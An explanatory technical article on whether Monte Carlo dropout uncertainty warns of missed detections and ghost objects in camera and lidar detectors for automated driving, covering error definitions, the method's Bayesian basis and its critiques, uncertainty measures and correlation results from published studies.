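# Does Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty predict missed detections and ghost objects in driving perception?

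## What are missed detections and ghost objects, and how is uncertainty tested as a warning of them?

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds cars, people and other objects in sensor data and marks each one with a box. Braking and steering depend on those boxes in a car with driver assistance or automated driving. Detectors make two kinds of errors that matter on the road. A missed detection is a real object for which the detector reports no matching box. A ghost object is a box the detector reports where no object of that kind exists.

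Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with random parts of it switched off and measures how much the runs disagree. Many researchers treat that disagreement as the network's uncertainty. It would be a valuable warning if it rose whenever the detector missed a cyclist or mistook a shadow for a person. It is hard to tell whether it does, because "predicts failures" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

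### From sensor data to boxes

A camera detector takes in one image, or several from cameras around the car. A lidar detector takes in a point cloud, the set of 3D points where laser pulses bounced off something. *PointPillars* (2019), for instance, describes a network that uses only lidar points to detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists, either in 3D or in a view from above. Both kinds of detector output a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

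The detector produces that list by narrowing down a much longer one. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces the steps inside two well-known camera detectors. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN starts from 1,000 candidate boxes and RetinaNet from 163,206. The network adjusts each box to fit the object more tightly and scores it for every class, including "background". It then discards any box whose scores for the target classes all fall below a cut-off. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, works down the list from the highest score and deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one of the same class. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a newer camera detector that can skip this last step for speed or keep it for the best accuracy.

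An object can be missed at almost any of these steps. Perhaps no candidate covers it, or the adjustment moves a good box off it. The classifier may mistake it for background or another kind of object. Duplicate removal can delete the right box because a badly placed neighbour scored higher.

### Counting misses and ghosts

Evaluators judge a detector's box by comparing it with boxes drawn by human annotators. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the error is 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33. Most evaluators require an IoU of at least 0.5 and the correct class, so a box labeled as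 a pedestrian would count as correct with the 10-pixel error but not with the 20-pixel one.

The number of misses depends on the rule for matching boxes to objects, which varies. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving scenes, requires an overlap of 70 percent for cars but only 50 percent for pedestrians and cyclists, according to its rules page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) accept a box if its class is right and its centre, seen from above, lies within two metres of the real object's, regardless of overlap.

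A hypothetical street scene has five annotated road users: cars A, B and C, a pedestrian and a cyclist. The detector returns six boxes with scores above the 0.3 cut-off, and a box must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated road user to count as a match.

| Reported class | Score | Best overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.95 | 0.85 with car A | correct |
| car | 0.90 | 0.70 with car B | correct |
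| car | 0.65 | 0.55 with car A | false (duplicate) |
| pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.60 with the pedestrian | correct |
| pedestrian | 0.45 | none; the box is on a shadow | false (ghost) |
| car | 0.40 | 0.35 with car C | false (badly placed) |

Three boxes are correct. The other three are false detections, meaning boxes that match no annotated object, and only one of them is a ghost. Two road users count as missed, the cyclist because it got no box and car C because its box is too far off. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, is 3/6 or 0.5. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector found, is 3/5 or 0.6.

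Moving the cut-off changes both. At 0.5, the ghost and the badly placed box disappear, and precision rises to 3/4 with no loss of recall. At 0.7, every remaining box is correct, but the correct box around the pedestrian is also gone, so recall drops to 2/5. Detectors are usually summarized by mean average precision (mAP), which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves, averaged over all classes.

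Real detectors often make both errors. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters ran three camera and three lidar detectors on nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore. For each detector, they chose the cut-off that best balanced precision against recall. The camera detectors missed 43 to 48 percent of the annotated pedestrians, and the lidar detectors missed 15 to 37 percent. Between 12 and 31 percent of the pedestrian boxes were false. Distance and occlusion most strongly influenced what the camera detectors missed.

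How many of those false boxes were ghosts depends on the definition, and researchers do not agree on one. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit that sorts detection errors, defines a "background error" as a box whose IoU with every annotated object is 0.1 or less. It counts duplicates, wrong classes and bad placement separately. But Kuznietsov and colleagues use "ghost detections" for false positives in general. So do Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022) in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, who warn that braking needlessly for one can lead to a rear-end collision. The difference matters for a warning system because the badly placed box on car C marks a real car, and slowing down for it may well be right.

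Some detections count as ghosts only because nobody annotated the object. The Stanford Cars dataset has annotations for only one car per photograph. *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving* (2021) attributes lost precision on that dataset to detectors finding the other cars and pedestrians in the frame. KITTI's rules reduce the problem by ignoring boxes in areas that annotators marked "don't care".

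The definitions in *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are the furthest from the everyday meaning. Lu and colleagues work with robots, not cars, and compare a network's output with dropout switched on to the same network's output with dropout off. They count a miss when a box appears only with dropout off, and a ghost when a box appears only with dropout on. If the network detected a person only with dropout on, that person would count as a ghost. They first discard the test images on which the network fails with dropout off, which should make such cases rare, but their counts still measure how dropout changes the output, not whether the output matches the scene.

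Official investigations have documented both kinds of problem on public roads. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an inquiry into "phantom braking" that covered 695,000 Teslas. Drivers had reported sudden drops of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records no collisions and does not establish that the software had detected an object that was not there, so ghost objects are only a plausible explanation.

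In the other case, in March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident report, shows that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and never as a pedestrian. Under the matching rule above, she was a missed pedestrian, even though the car was tracking something at that spot all along. The investigators gave the safety operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, so a precaution against ghost objects made a missed detection more dangerous.

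### Two reasons to be uncertain

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of the motorized tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe. A detector trained only on European streets should have epistemic uncertainty about tricycles, which training on pictures of them would reduce.

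Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the sensor data. A distant car may return only a few lidar points, and a camera at night records little detail. More training data would not recover this missing information.

In Bayesian terms, both enter the same formula for the prediction y, given the sensor input x and the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

W stands for the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The factor p(W | D) describes how uncertain those weights remain given the training data, which is the epistemic part. The factor p(y | x, W) describes how much the answer would still vary if the weights were known exactly, which is the aleatoric part. Monte Carlo dropout is meant to estimate the epistemic part, so it may give no warning of some errors. A detector trained on thousands of night-time images may still miss a man in dark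 clothing, and the dropout runs may agree with one another when it does.

### Three claims and their tests

The claim that is easiest to support concerns trends. It holds that uncertainty and errors rise together from one dataset or setting to the next, so that a detector which does worse at night is also more uncertain at night, on average. The evidence is one pair of numbers per setting. The usual statistic is Spearman correlation, which ignores the values and compares only their order. For n settings without ties,

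ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a setting's rank by uncertainty and its rank by errors. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

The p-value for ρ is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which is hard to achieve with only a few settings. Five settings can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, about 0.017. Swapping two neighbouring settings leaves ρ at 0.9 but raises p to 0.083. With four settings, even a perfect match gives 2/24, also 0.083, so no result can be significant, however good the method. A result may therefore lack the asterisk that marks significance because the experiment was small, just as easily as because the measure is useless.

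A stricter claim, about separation, is that false detections are more uncertain than correct ones within one setting. Every box is a data point, and the natural statistic is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) studies how well uncertainty distinguishes true from false boxes on KITTI and other datasets, with Monte Carlo dropout as one of the methods compared.

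A large gap in mean uncertainty between false and correct detections does not guarantee that uncertainty can tell them apart. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests a method that alters the image instead of the network. It reports mean uncertainties about 4 to 11 times higher for false detections than for correct ones, and concludes that the gap helps to isolate the false ones. That may be true, but a few boxes with extreme uncertainty can produce such a gap even when most false detections have about the same uncertainty as correct ones.

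Some researchers also use Spearman correlation within a single setting, scoring each prediction as wrong (1) or right (0). The results tend to look feeble, partly for an arithmetical reason. If q is the share of wrong predictions and no two uncertainties tie, then

ρ = √(3q(1 − q)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested Monte Carlo dropout on human activity recognition rather than object detection, using a model with a 36.5 percent error rate. They found ρ between 0.26 and 0.28 and AUROC between 0.65 and 0.66. At that error rate, even a perfect ranking would reach a ρ of only about 0.83, and at a 2 percent error rate the maximum would be about 0.24. A correlation of 0.25 between boxes therefore means something very different from a correlation of 0.25 between datasets.

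An engineer wants something stronger, a threshold on uncertainty that catches enough failures to be useful as an alarm. The test limits how many correct detections may be lost, for instance to 5 percent, and measures the share of false detections that the threshold catches within that limit. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, measured this share for a camera detector on KITTI and on BDD100K, a driving dataset with more varied weather and light. They accept that uncertainty correlates with errors, but they found that correct and false detections overlap heavily in uncertainty. Without further processing, no single type of uncertainty caught more than 15 percent of the false detections on KITTI or 2 percent on BDD100K. Calibration, scaling by box size and a tuned mixture of types raised these figures to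 about 72 and 38 percent, but the tuning gave almost no weight to the epistemic uncertainty from dropout.

Even a threshold that removes 72 percent of false detections can delete more correct boxes than false ones. On KITTI, the detector made roughly 20 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, so the threshold would remove about 14 false boxes and 50 correct ones. On BDD100K, where it made about 310 false detections per 1,000 correct ones, removing 118 or so of the false boxes would also remove 50 correct ones. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that such a filter adds no boxes, so recall can only fall, as each correct box it deletes becomes a missed detection. An object that never received a box has no box uncertainty to threshold, so neither this test nor AUROC over reported boxes covers it.

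An invented example shows how uncertainty can follow a perfect trend and still be a poor warning of false boxes. A team tests a detector in clear daylight, at dusk, at night, in rain and in rain at night. The mean uncertainty of its boxes is 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 respectively, and the share of false boxes is 4, 7, 10, 14 and 20 percent. The two orders agree, so ρ is 1 and p is 0.017. In a sample of 100 boxes from the rainy night with that same share, 20 are false.

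| Uncertainty of the box | Correct boxes | False boxes |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.15 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 36 | 13 |
| above 0.20 | 4 | 3 |

If boxes in the same band count as ties, the AUROC is about 0.67, clearly better than chance. A threshold of 0.20 rejects 3 of the 20 false boxes and 4 of the 80 correct ones (5 percent). Lowering it to 0.15 rejects 16 of the 20 false boxes but also half of the correct ones. Rain and darkness have raised the uncertainty of nearly every box in the scene, including the correct ones. A car could reasonably slow down when the average uncertainty is high, but the average would not show which boxes are false.

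## How does Monte Carlo dropout produce an uncertainty estimate from an object detector?

An ordinary neural network gives the same output every time it processes the same image. With Monte Carlo dropout, the output varies between runs only because of dropout, which researchers first used during training to stop networks from fitting the training examples too closely.

### Dropout in training and in use

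Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. Dropout multiplies the list by a random mask:

z′ = z ⊙ m

Here z is the list of activations, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and each entry of the mask m is 0 with probability p (the dropout rate) and 1 otherwise. Every training example gets a new mask, so the network cannot come to depend on any one unit. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and rescale the weights to compensate for all the units being on.

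Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at test time. They started from the Bayesian integral in the previous section, which contains the posterior distribution of the weights, p(W | D). This distribution is impossible to compute exactly for a network with millions of weights, so they replaced it with a simpler one, q(W). To sample from q, one takes a fixed set of weight matrices and sets randomly chosen columns to zero. Zeroing a column has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so each sample from q is the network with one particular dropout mask. (In their formulas, p is the probability of keeping a unit, whereas here it is the probability of dropping one.)

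The fixed matrices should bring q as close as possible to the posterior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and minimizing it here comes down to minimizing

−Σₙ ∫ q(W) log p(yₙ | xₙ, W) dW + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The sum runs over the training examples and is small when the network fits them well even with units missing. The second term is small when q stays close to the prior p(W), the distribution the modeller assumes for the weights before training. Gal and Ghahramani estimated each integral with a single random mask, as dropout training does each time it processes an example. They approximated the second term by weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many networks already use in training. With suitable constants, the expression becomes the ordinary training loss of a network with dropout and weight decay. On this argument, anyone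 who has trained such a network has already fitted q and only needs to keep dropout on to sample from it.

The prediction is the average over T forward passes:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, Wₜ)

where Wₜ is the set of weights left after the mask of pass t. The more the passes scatter around this average, the higher the estimated epistemic uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They rotated a 1 in steps to make 12 images. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5, and the last five as 7. Over 100 passes, the scores for different digits overlapped heavily in the middle images, although a single pass could still give the wrong digit a high probability. They also trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements and had them predict values far beyond the data. One network confidently predicted a senseless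 value with dropout off, and its prediction was still senseless with dropout on but varied widely between passes. An engineer would want a detector's output to vary in the same way when it mistakes a shadow for a person.

### Do the passes sample from the posterior?

Several researchers have disputed the Bayesian reading, and Ghahramani himself co-wrote one of the critiques. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) pointed out that the KL divergence in the derivation is undefined, because dropout puts all its probability on separate points in weight space and a Gaussian prior gives every single point zero probability. Gal and Ghahramani had suggested blurring each point with a little noise, and Gal later suggested restricting the weights to a finite grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both repairs lead to the same well-defined objective as the noise shrinks and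 the grid becomes finer, but they left open whether minimizing that objective gives a sensible approximation of the posterior.

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) concluded that it is not. They fitted a model with only 10 weights, whose exact posterior they could calculate. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of this model, and none of them was the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with about 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

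The infinite value is less serious than it sounds, because a handful of samples from the exact posterior would also score infinity on this measure, and a detector never uses more than a handful. A more serious problem is that each of the 1,024 versions is the same set of fitted weights with some entries zeroed, so the pattern they form is built into the method. That pattern would look much the same whether the data left one plausible solution or two.

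Another objection is that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with a fixed dropout rate, repeating every training example many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A posterior would narrow, because the repeats would count as additional observations. The paper calls the case somewhat contrived, but its cause, a dropout rate that does not depend on the data, is present whenever the rate is chosen by hand.

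Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for a network with one hidden layer followed by dropout, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. Along a line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If it is low at two clusters of training data, it must also be low directly between them, where there is no data. Networks with two or more hidden layers can in principle avoid this limit, but in the paper's experiments on small datasets, the trained networks often had much the same fault. Detectors are far deeper and take images as input, so the experiments are a reason for caution but do not settle whether detectors share the fault.

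Gal, Hron and Kendall gave the best reply to the complaint about data in *Concrete Dropout* (2017), a year before Osband's proof. They agreed that the dropout rate has to fall as data accumulate, and replaced the on-off mask with a smooth approximation so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. On artificial data, the fitted rates started near 0.5 with 10 examples and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. Osband and colleagues accepted this as an improvement but noted that it does not guarantee closeness to the exact posterior. The defence is of little use for detectors whose rate was set by hand, including all those described below.

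Le Folgoc and colleagues also interpreted the method as a crude approximation to a different model, in which every weight has its own on-off switch. Fitting this model to data changes the weights but not the switches' probabilities, which the user chooses.

Many people still use the method despite this objection. Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025) mention the objection in *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, a paper on fluid flow, but call the method valuable. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, continues to describe each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior.

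If the critics are right, the disagreement between passes still measures something, namely how much a prediction depends on a few units. Suppose n active units contribute equally to the score for "car". With dropout rate p, the standard deviation of the score divided by its mean is

√(p / ((1 − p)n))

At a dropout rate of 0.5, this is 0.1 when 100 units contribute and 0.5 when only four do. A familiar type of car may well activate many units and an odd shadow only a few, which would give the shadow the higher uncertainty. This isn't guaranteed, but researchers can test whether it happens without settling the Bayesian question. On this basis, however, they can't interpret the numbers as probabilities of error or compare them between detectors with different dropout settings. Any alarm threshold has to come from measured failures of the detector in question.

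### Where the dropout layers go

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Few detectors are built that way, and most studies add dropout in one part of the network.

The lidar detector in Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer's *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) follows the theory most closely. Its design follows Faster R-CNN, with one part of the network proposing regions that may contain a vehicle and another classifying each region and fitting a box to it. Between the two parts, Feng and colleagues put three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer, and applied dropout after each layer. They trained the detector with the same dropout that they used for prediction.

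In contrast, Catak, Yue and Ali used already trained camera detectors in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*. They inserted dropout into the last three convolutional layers of YOLO and after the convolutional layers in the main body of two versions of SSD. (A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image.) They then loaded the existing weights without retraining. Lu, Ali and colleagues (2024) did much the same with six pre-trained detectors, including versions of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, in *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software*. These detectors find stickers on laptops for a cleaning robot rather than road users. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2021) also worked on robot vision in *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection*, and added dropout to a single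 layer near the output of a two-stage detector.

| Detector | Place of the dropout | Rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar network of Faster R-CNN type | three fully connected layers after the region proposals | 0.5 | 40 |
| YOLO | last three convolutional layers | 0.1 to 0.5 | 20 |
| SSD300 and SSD512 | convolutional layers of the main body | 0.1 to 0.5 | 20 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade (robot vision) | one layer in the part that classifies regions | 0.3 | 3 |

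Researchers often insert dropout after training because trained weights for the well-known detectors are free to download, while retraining a large detector takes a lot of compute, and retraining it for every candidate dropout rate takes even more. But the derivation covers only networks trained with dropout. A network trained without it has not fitted the approximate posterior q, so the Bayesian argument, even if sound, does not apply. The passes then measure how well the detector tolerates dropped units, which were not part of its training.

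The position of the dropout also limits which errors it can reveal. In Gal and Ghahramani's digit network, dropout came only before the last layer. The algebra in Foong and colleagues' proof then gives the variance of each raw output, the score before the network turns it into a probability:

variance = p(1 − p) Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ²

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢ is its weight in the output. This variance excludes uncertainty from all earlier layers. If those layers fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, the activations hᵢ and the variance are the same as for an empty road. Dropout in earlier layers could expose some of these failures, but it disturbs the activations in every later layer. Catak, Yue and Ali applied dropout only in the last layers of YOLO, partly because they expected dropout in every layer to make the predictions unstable.

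The effect of the dropout rate on uncertainty depends on whether the network was trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in one of their carbon dioxide networks. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two were almost indistinguishable. Gal and colleagues explain that a network trained at a fixed rate can compensate by shrinking its weights, which reduces its variance. A network with dropout inserted after training can't adjust its weights this way. In Catak, Yue and Ali's detectors, uncertainty rose with the rate, most clearly above 0.3. They recommend a low rate so that the method does not create the uncertainty it is supposed to measure.

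More passes make the uncertainty estimate less noisy without changing what it estimates. If the values from T passes follow a normal distribution, the typical error of a variance estimate, as a share of the true variance, is √(2/(T − 1)). That is about 23 percent with 40 passes, 32 percent with 20 and 100 percent with three. Estimating an average takes far fewer passes. Gal and Ghahramani drew their curves with 1,000 passes but found 10 enough for a reasonable mean. Every pass takes computing time, although the layers before the first dropout layer only have to run once.

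### Dropping whole regions

Ordinary dropout works poorly in convolutional layers. Neighbouring activations describe overlapping patches of the image and carry much the same information, so switching one off removes very little. DropBlock switches off whole squares of neighbouring activations. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (Deepshikha, Srijith and colleagues, 2021) applied it during both training and prediction in the camera detectors YOLOv4 and YOLOv5.

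DropBlock picks random positions in a layer's grid of activations, sets a square around each one to zero, and scales up the remaining activations to compensate. Its two parameters are the width of the square and the probability that a position becomes a centre. This probability is much smaller than an ordinary dropout rate because each centre removes many activations. For instance, with squares 7 positions wide and a probability of 0.002, DropBlock removes about 10 percent of the grid (49 × 0.002).

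Deepshikha and colleagues extend Gal and Ghahramani's argument to DropBlock. They argue that zeroing a square of the grid has the same effect as zeroing the copy of the filter that reads that square, so the passes again sample from a distribution over weights. Their derivation assumes that the filter moves by its full width at each step, so that no two of its positions overlap. In most convolutional layers the positions do overlap, so zeroing one square removes only part of the input to several neighbouring outputs. The objections to treating ordinary dropout as a posterior also apply to DropBlock. Its practical advantage is that it can hide a whole wheel or head from the later layers. If the detector still finds the car or pedestrian, the detection doesn't depend on that feature alone.

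### Which boxes belong to the same object?

Software has to match the boxes that describe the same object across passes before it can compute any variance. A detector may return seven boxes in the first pass, six in the second and eight in the third, in no fixed order and all in slightly different positions. A classifier doesn't need this matching step because each pass returns one list of probabilities with the classes in the same order.

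One way to avoid this problem is to combine the passes before duplicate removal. Feng and colleagues keep the proposed regions fixed and run only the later layers repeatedly, so each region has its own set of 40 scores and 40 boxes. Detectors without a proposal stage, such as RetinaNet, start from a fixed grid of candidate boxes, so a program can combine the passes for each candidate. With fixed regions, however, the passes don't vary in which regions they examine, and an object for which the first stage proposes no region gets no passes.

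Grouping after duplicate removal works with any detector, because it needs only the final boxes. Lyu and colleagues put two boxes in the same group if their overlap (IoU) exceeds a threshold, then use the group's most confident box to represent the object. They found that this gave better detections than averaging the boxes. However, matching by overlap separates the boxes that disagree most. The earlier pedestrian's box had an IoU of only 0.33 after a shift of 20 pixels. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that alternates between these two positions produces two groups with no disagreement within either, instead of one very uncertain pedestrian.

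Catak, Yue and Ali instead group the centres of the boxes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points. It starts a cluster wherever at least three centres lie within 100 pixels of one another and keeps adding centres within that distance of the cluster's dense part. This can group an object's boxes even when they shift between passes, but it can also merge different objects. If two parked cars have centres 80 pixels apart and four passes find both in exactly the same places, DBSCAN puts all eight boxes into one cluster. The position of the left edge then has a variance of about 1,829 square pixels, although neither car's box has moved. A whole row of parked cars can merge this way, each linked to the next. The 100-pixel radius is also a third of the image width in Stanford Cars, one of their datasets, but only a twelfth in KITTI.

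Lu and colleagues use HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to the density of the points and so needs no fixed radius. They also require at least three boxes per cluster, so an object that appears in only one or two of the 20 passes is usually excluded from the calculation as noise, even though such detections are among the least certain.

### Five measures of disagreement

After grouping, each object has W boxes, where W is at most the number of passes T. Lu and colleagues compute five measures from each group. Three of them use the class probabilities, where s_k(c) is the probability of class c in the k-th box and s̄(c) is its average over the group.

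The variation ratio is the share of boxes whose top class differs from the most common one. If n_max boxes agree on the most common class, then

VR = 1 − n_max/W

Predictive entropy describes how evenly the averaged probabilities spread over the classes:

PE = −Σ_c s̄(c) log s̄(c)

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual boxes:

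MI = PE − (1/W) Σ_k [−Σ_c s_k(c) log s_k(c)]

What remains is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between passes. With base-2 logarithms, both are in bits.

Suppose there are two classes, "car" and "not a car", and four passes give an object car probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The mean is 0.7, so the predictive entropy is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits. The four passes have entropies of 0.47, 0.72, 0.47 and 0.72 bits, which average 0.60, and the mutual information is about 0.29 bits. If all four passes give 0.7 instead, the predictive entropy is the same, but the mutual information is zero. Each pass is then equally uncertain, as might happen with a distant blur, and none of that uncertainty counts as uncertainty about the model.

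| Car probabilities | Mean | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.88 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 (fourth box discarded) | 0.87 | 0 | 0.57 bits | 0.01 bits |

The last row shows what happens if the detector discards boxes with scores below 0.3 before anyone groups them. The one dissenting pass disappears, and nearly all of the mutual information goes with it. Feng and colleagues avoid this because they keep the scores of every pass for each region. (The approximate formula for mutual information printed in their paper omits half of the first entropy term. Applied to the first row, it would give a negative number, which mutual information can never be.)

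The other two measures concern the position of the box. Total variance adds up the variances of its coordinates, which for a camera image are the left, top, right and bottom edges:

TV = Σ_v (1/(W − 1)) Σ_k (v_k − v̄)²

where v runs over the coordinates and v̄ is the average of v over the group. Feng and colleagues divide by the number of passes instead of W − 1, and their lidar boxes have 24 coordinates, three for each of eight corners.

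Prediction surface comes from Catak, Yue and Ali. For each of the four corners of the box, they collect its positions over the passes and draw the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The uncertainty of the object is the average area of the four shapes:

PS = ¼ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)

For example, a box around a car might have its left edge at 100 pixels, right edge at 180, top at 50 and bottom at 110. If four passes shift the whole box from this position by (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 10) pixels, the left edge is at 100, 110, 110 and 100, which gives a variance of 100/3, or 33.3. The other three edges have the same variance, so the total variance is 133.3 square pixels. The four positions of each corner form a square with 10-pixel sides, so the prediction surface is 100 square pixels.

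If the box only slides sideways, by 0, 10, −10 and 0 pixels, the left and right edges each have a variance of 66.7 and the other two have none, so the total variance is again 133.3. But every corner moves along a straight line, which has no area, so the prediction surface is zero. This measure would therefore show no uncertainty for a cyclist whose predicted box varies only in horizontal position.

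Both measures also grow with the size of the box in the image. If the same car appears twice as wide and twice as tall, and its predicted box coordinates vary in proportion, both values quadruple.

Disagreement between passes may not be the best guide to how far off a box is. Lyu and colleagues had to attach a spatial uncertainty to every box for a robot-vision competition that used simulated video. They tried calculating it from the grouped boxes, but scored better when they set it in proportion to the box's width and height.

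None of the five measures accounts for how many passes found the object. If three of 20 passes return identical boxes with identical scores and the other 17 return nothing, the variation ratio, mutual information, total variance and prediction surface are all zero. The ratio W/T would reveal the problem, but none of the formulas includes it.

Catak, Yue and Ali then average the values of all objects in an image, as do Lu and colleagues. This works for comparing images or datasets, but it can hide a ghost object's high uncertainty. If an image has nine real cars with a prediction surface of 20 square pixels each and one ghost object with 400, its average is 58. An image with ten real cars at 60 each has an average of 60, so it ranks as more uncertain.

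## Does uncertainty rise as camera detectors become less accurate?

On average, uncertainty rises as camera detectors become less accurate. The correlation is usually weak between single images but can be very strong between large sets of images. Some of this correlation may come from how researchers combine their measurements.

### Three detectors on four datasets

The most direct test on driving images is Catak, Yue and Ali's *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*. For YOLO, SSD300 and SSD512, they calculated the Pearson correlation (r) between the prediction surface, their measure of uncertainty, and IoU at nine dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It should be negative if uncertainty is a sign of error.

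| Dataset | Detector | r at dropout rate 0.1 (p-value) | r over all nine rates | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | YOLO | −0.23 (0.0005) | −0.13 to −0.32 | 0.054 |
| KITTI | SSD300 | −0.21 (0.0002) | −0.21 to −0.41 | 0.0002 |
| KITTI | SSD512 | −0.31 (<0.0001) | −0.21 to −0.44 | 0.005 |
| Berkeley DeepDrive | YOLO | −0.37 (<0.0001) | −0.15 to −0.47 | 0.060 |
| Berkeley DeepDrive | SSD300 | −0.38 (<0.0001) | −0.21 to −0.44 | 0.010 |
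| Berkeley DeepDrive | SSD512 | −0.49 (<0.0001) | −0.26 to −0.68 | 0.011 |
| NEXET | YOLO | −0.40 (<0.0001) | −0.19 to −0.40 | 0.041 |
| NEXET | SSD300 | −0.20 (0.006) | −0.16 to −0.33 | 0.025 |
| NEXET | SSD512 | −0.17 (0.046) | −0.17 to −0.33 | 0.046 |
| Stanford Cars | YOLO | −0.50 (<0.0001) | −0.50 to −0.78 | <0.0001 |
| Stanford Cars | SSD300 | −0.28 (<0.0001) | −0.25 to −0.48 | <0.0001 |
| Stanford Cars | SSD512 | −0.42 (<0.0001) | −0.28 to −0.58 | <0.0001 |

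All 108 coefficients are negative. Two p-values in the results table are above 0.05, although Catak, Yue and Ali write that all of them are below it. Both are for YOLO, 0.054 on KITTI at a dropout rate of 0.20 and 0.060 on Berkeley DeepDrive at a rate of 0.40.

In 108 tests, about five p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if uncertainty and IoU were unrelated. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by setting a much stricter limit for the smallest p-value and relaxing it step by step for the larger ones. After the correction, 82 of the 108 results remain significant, and 16 of the 26 that don't are on NEXET. The consistent sign is better evidence than any single p-value, although results from nine dropout rates on the same detector and dataset are not independent of one another.

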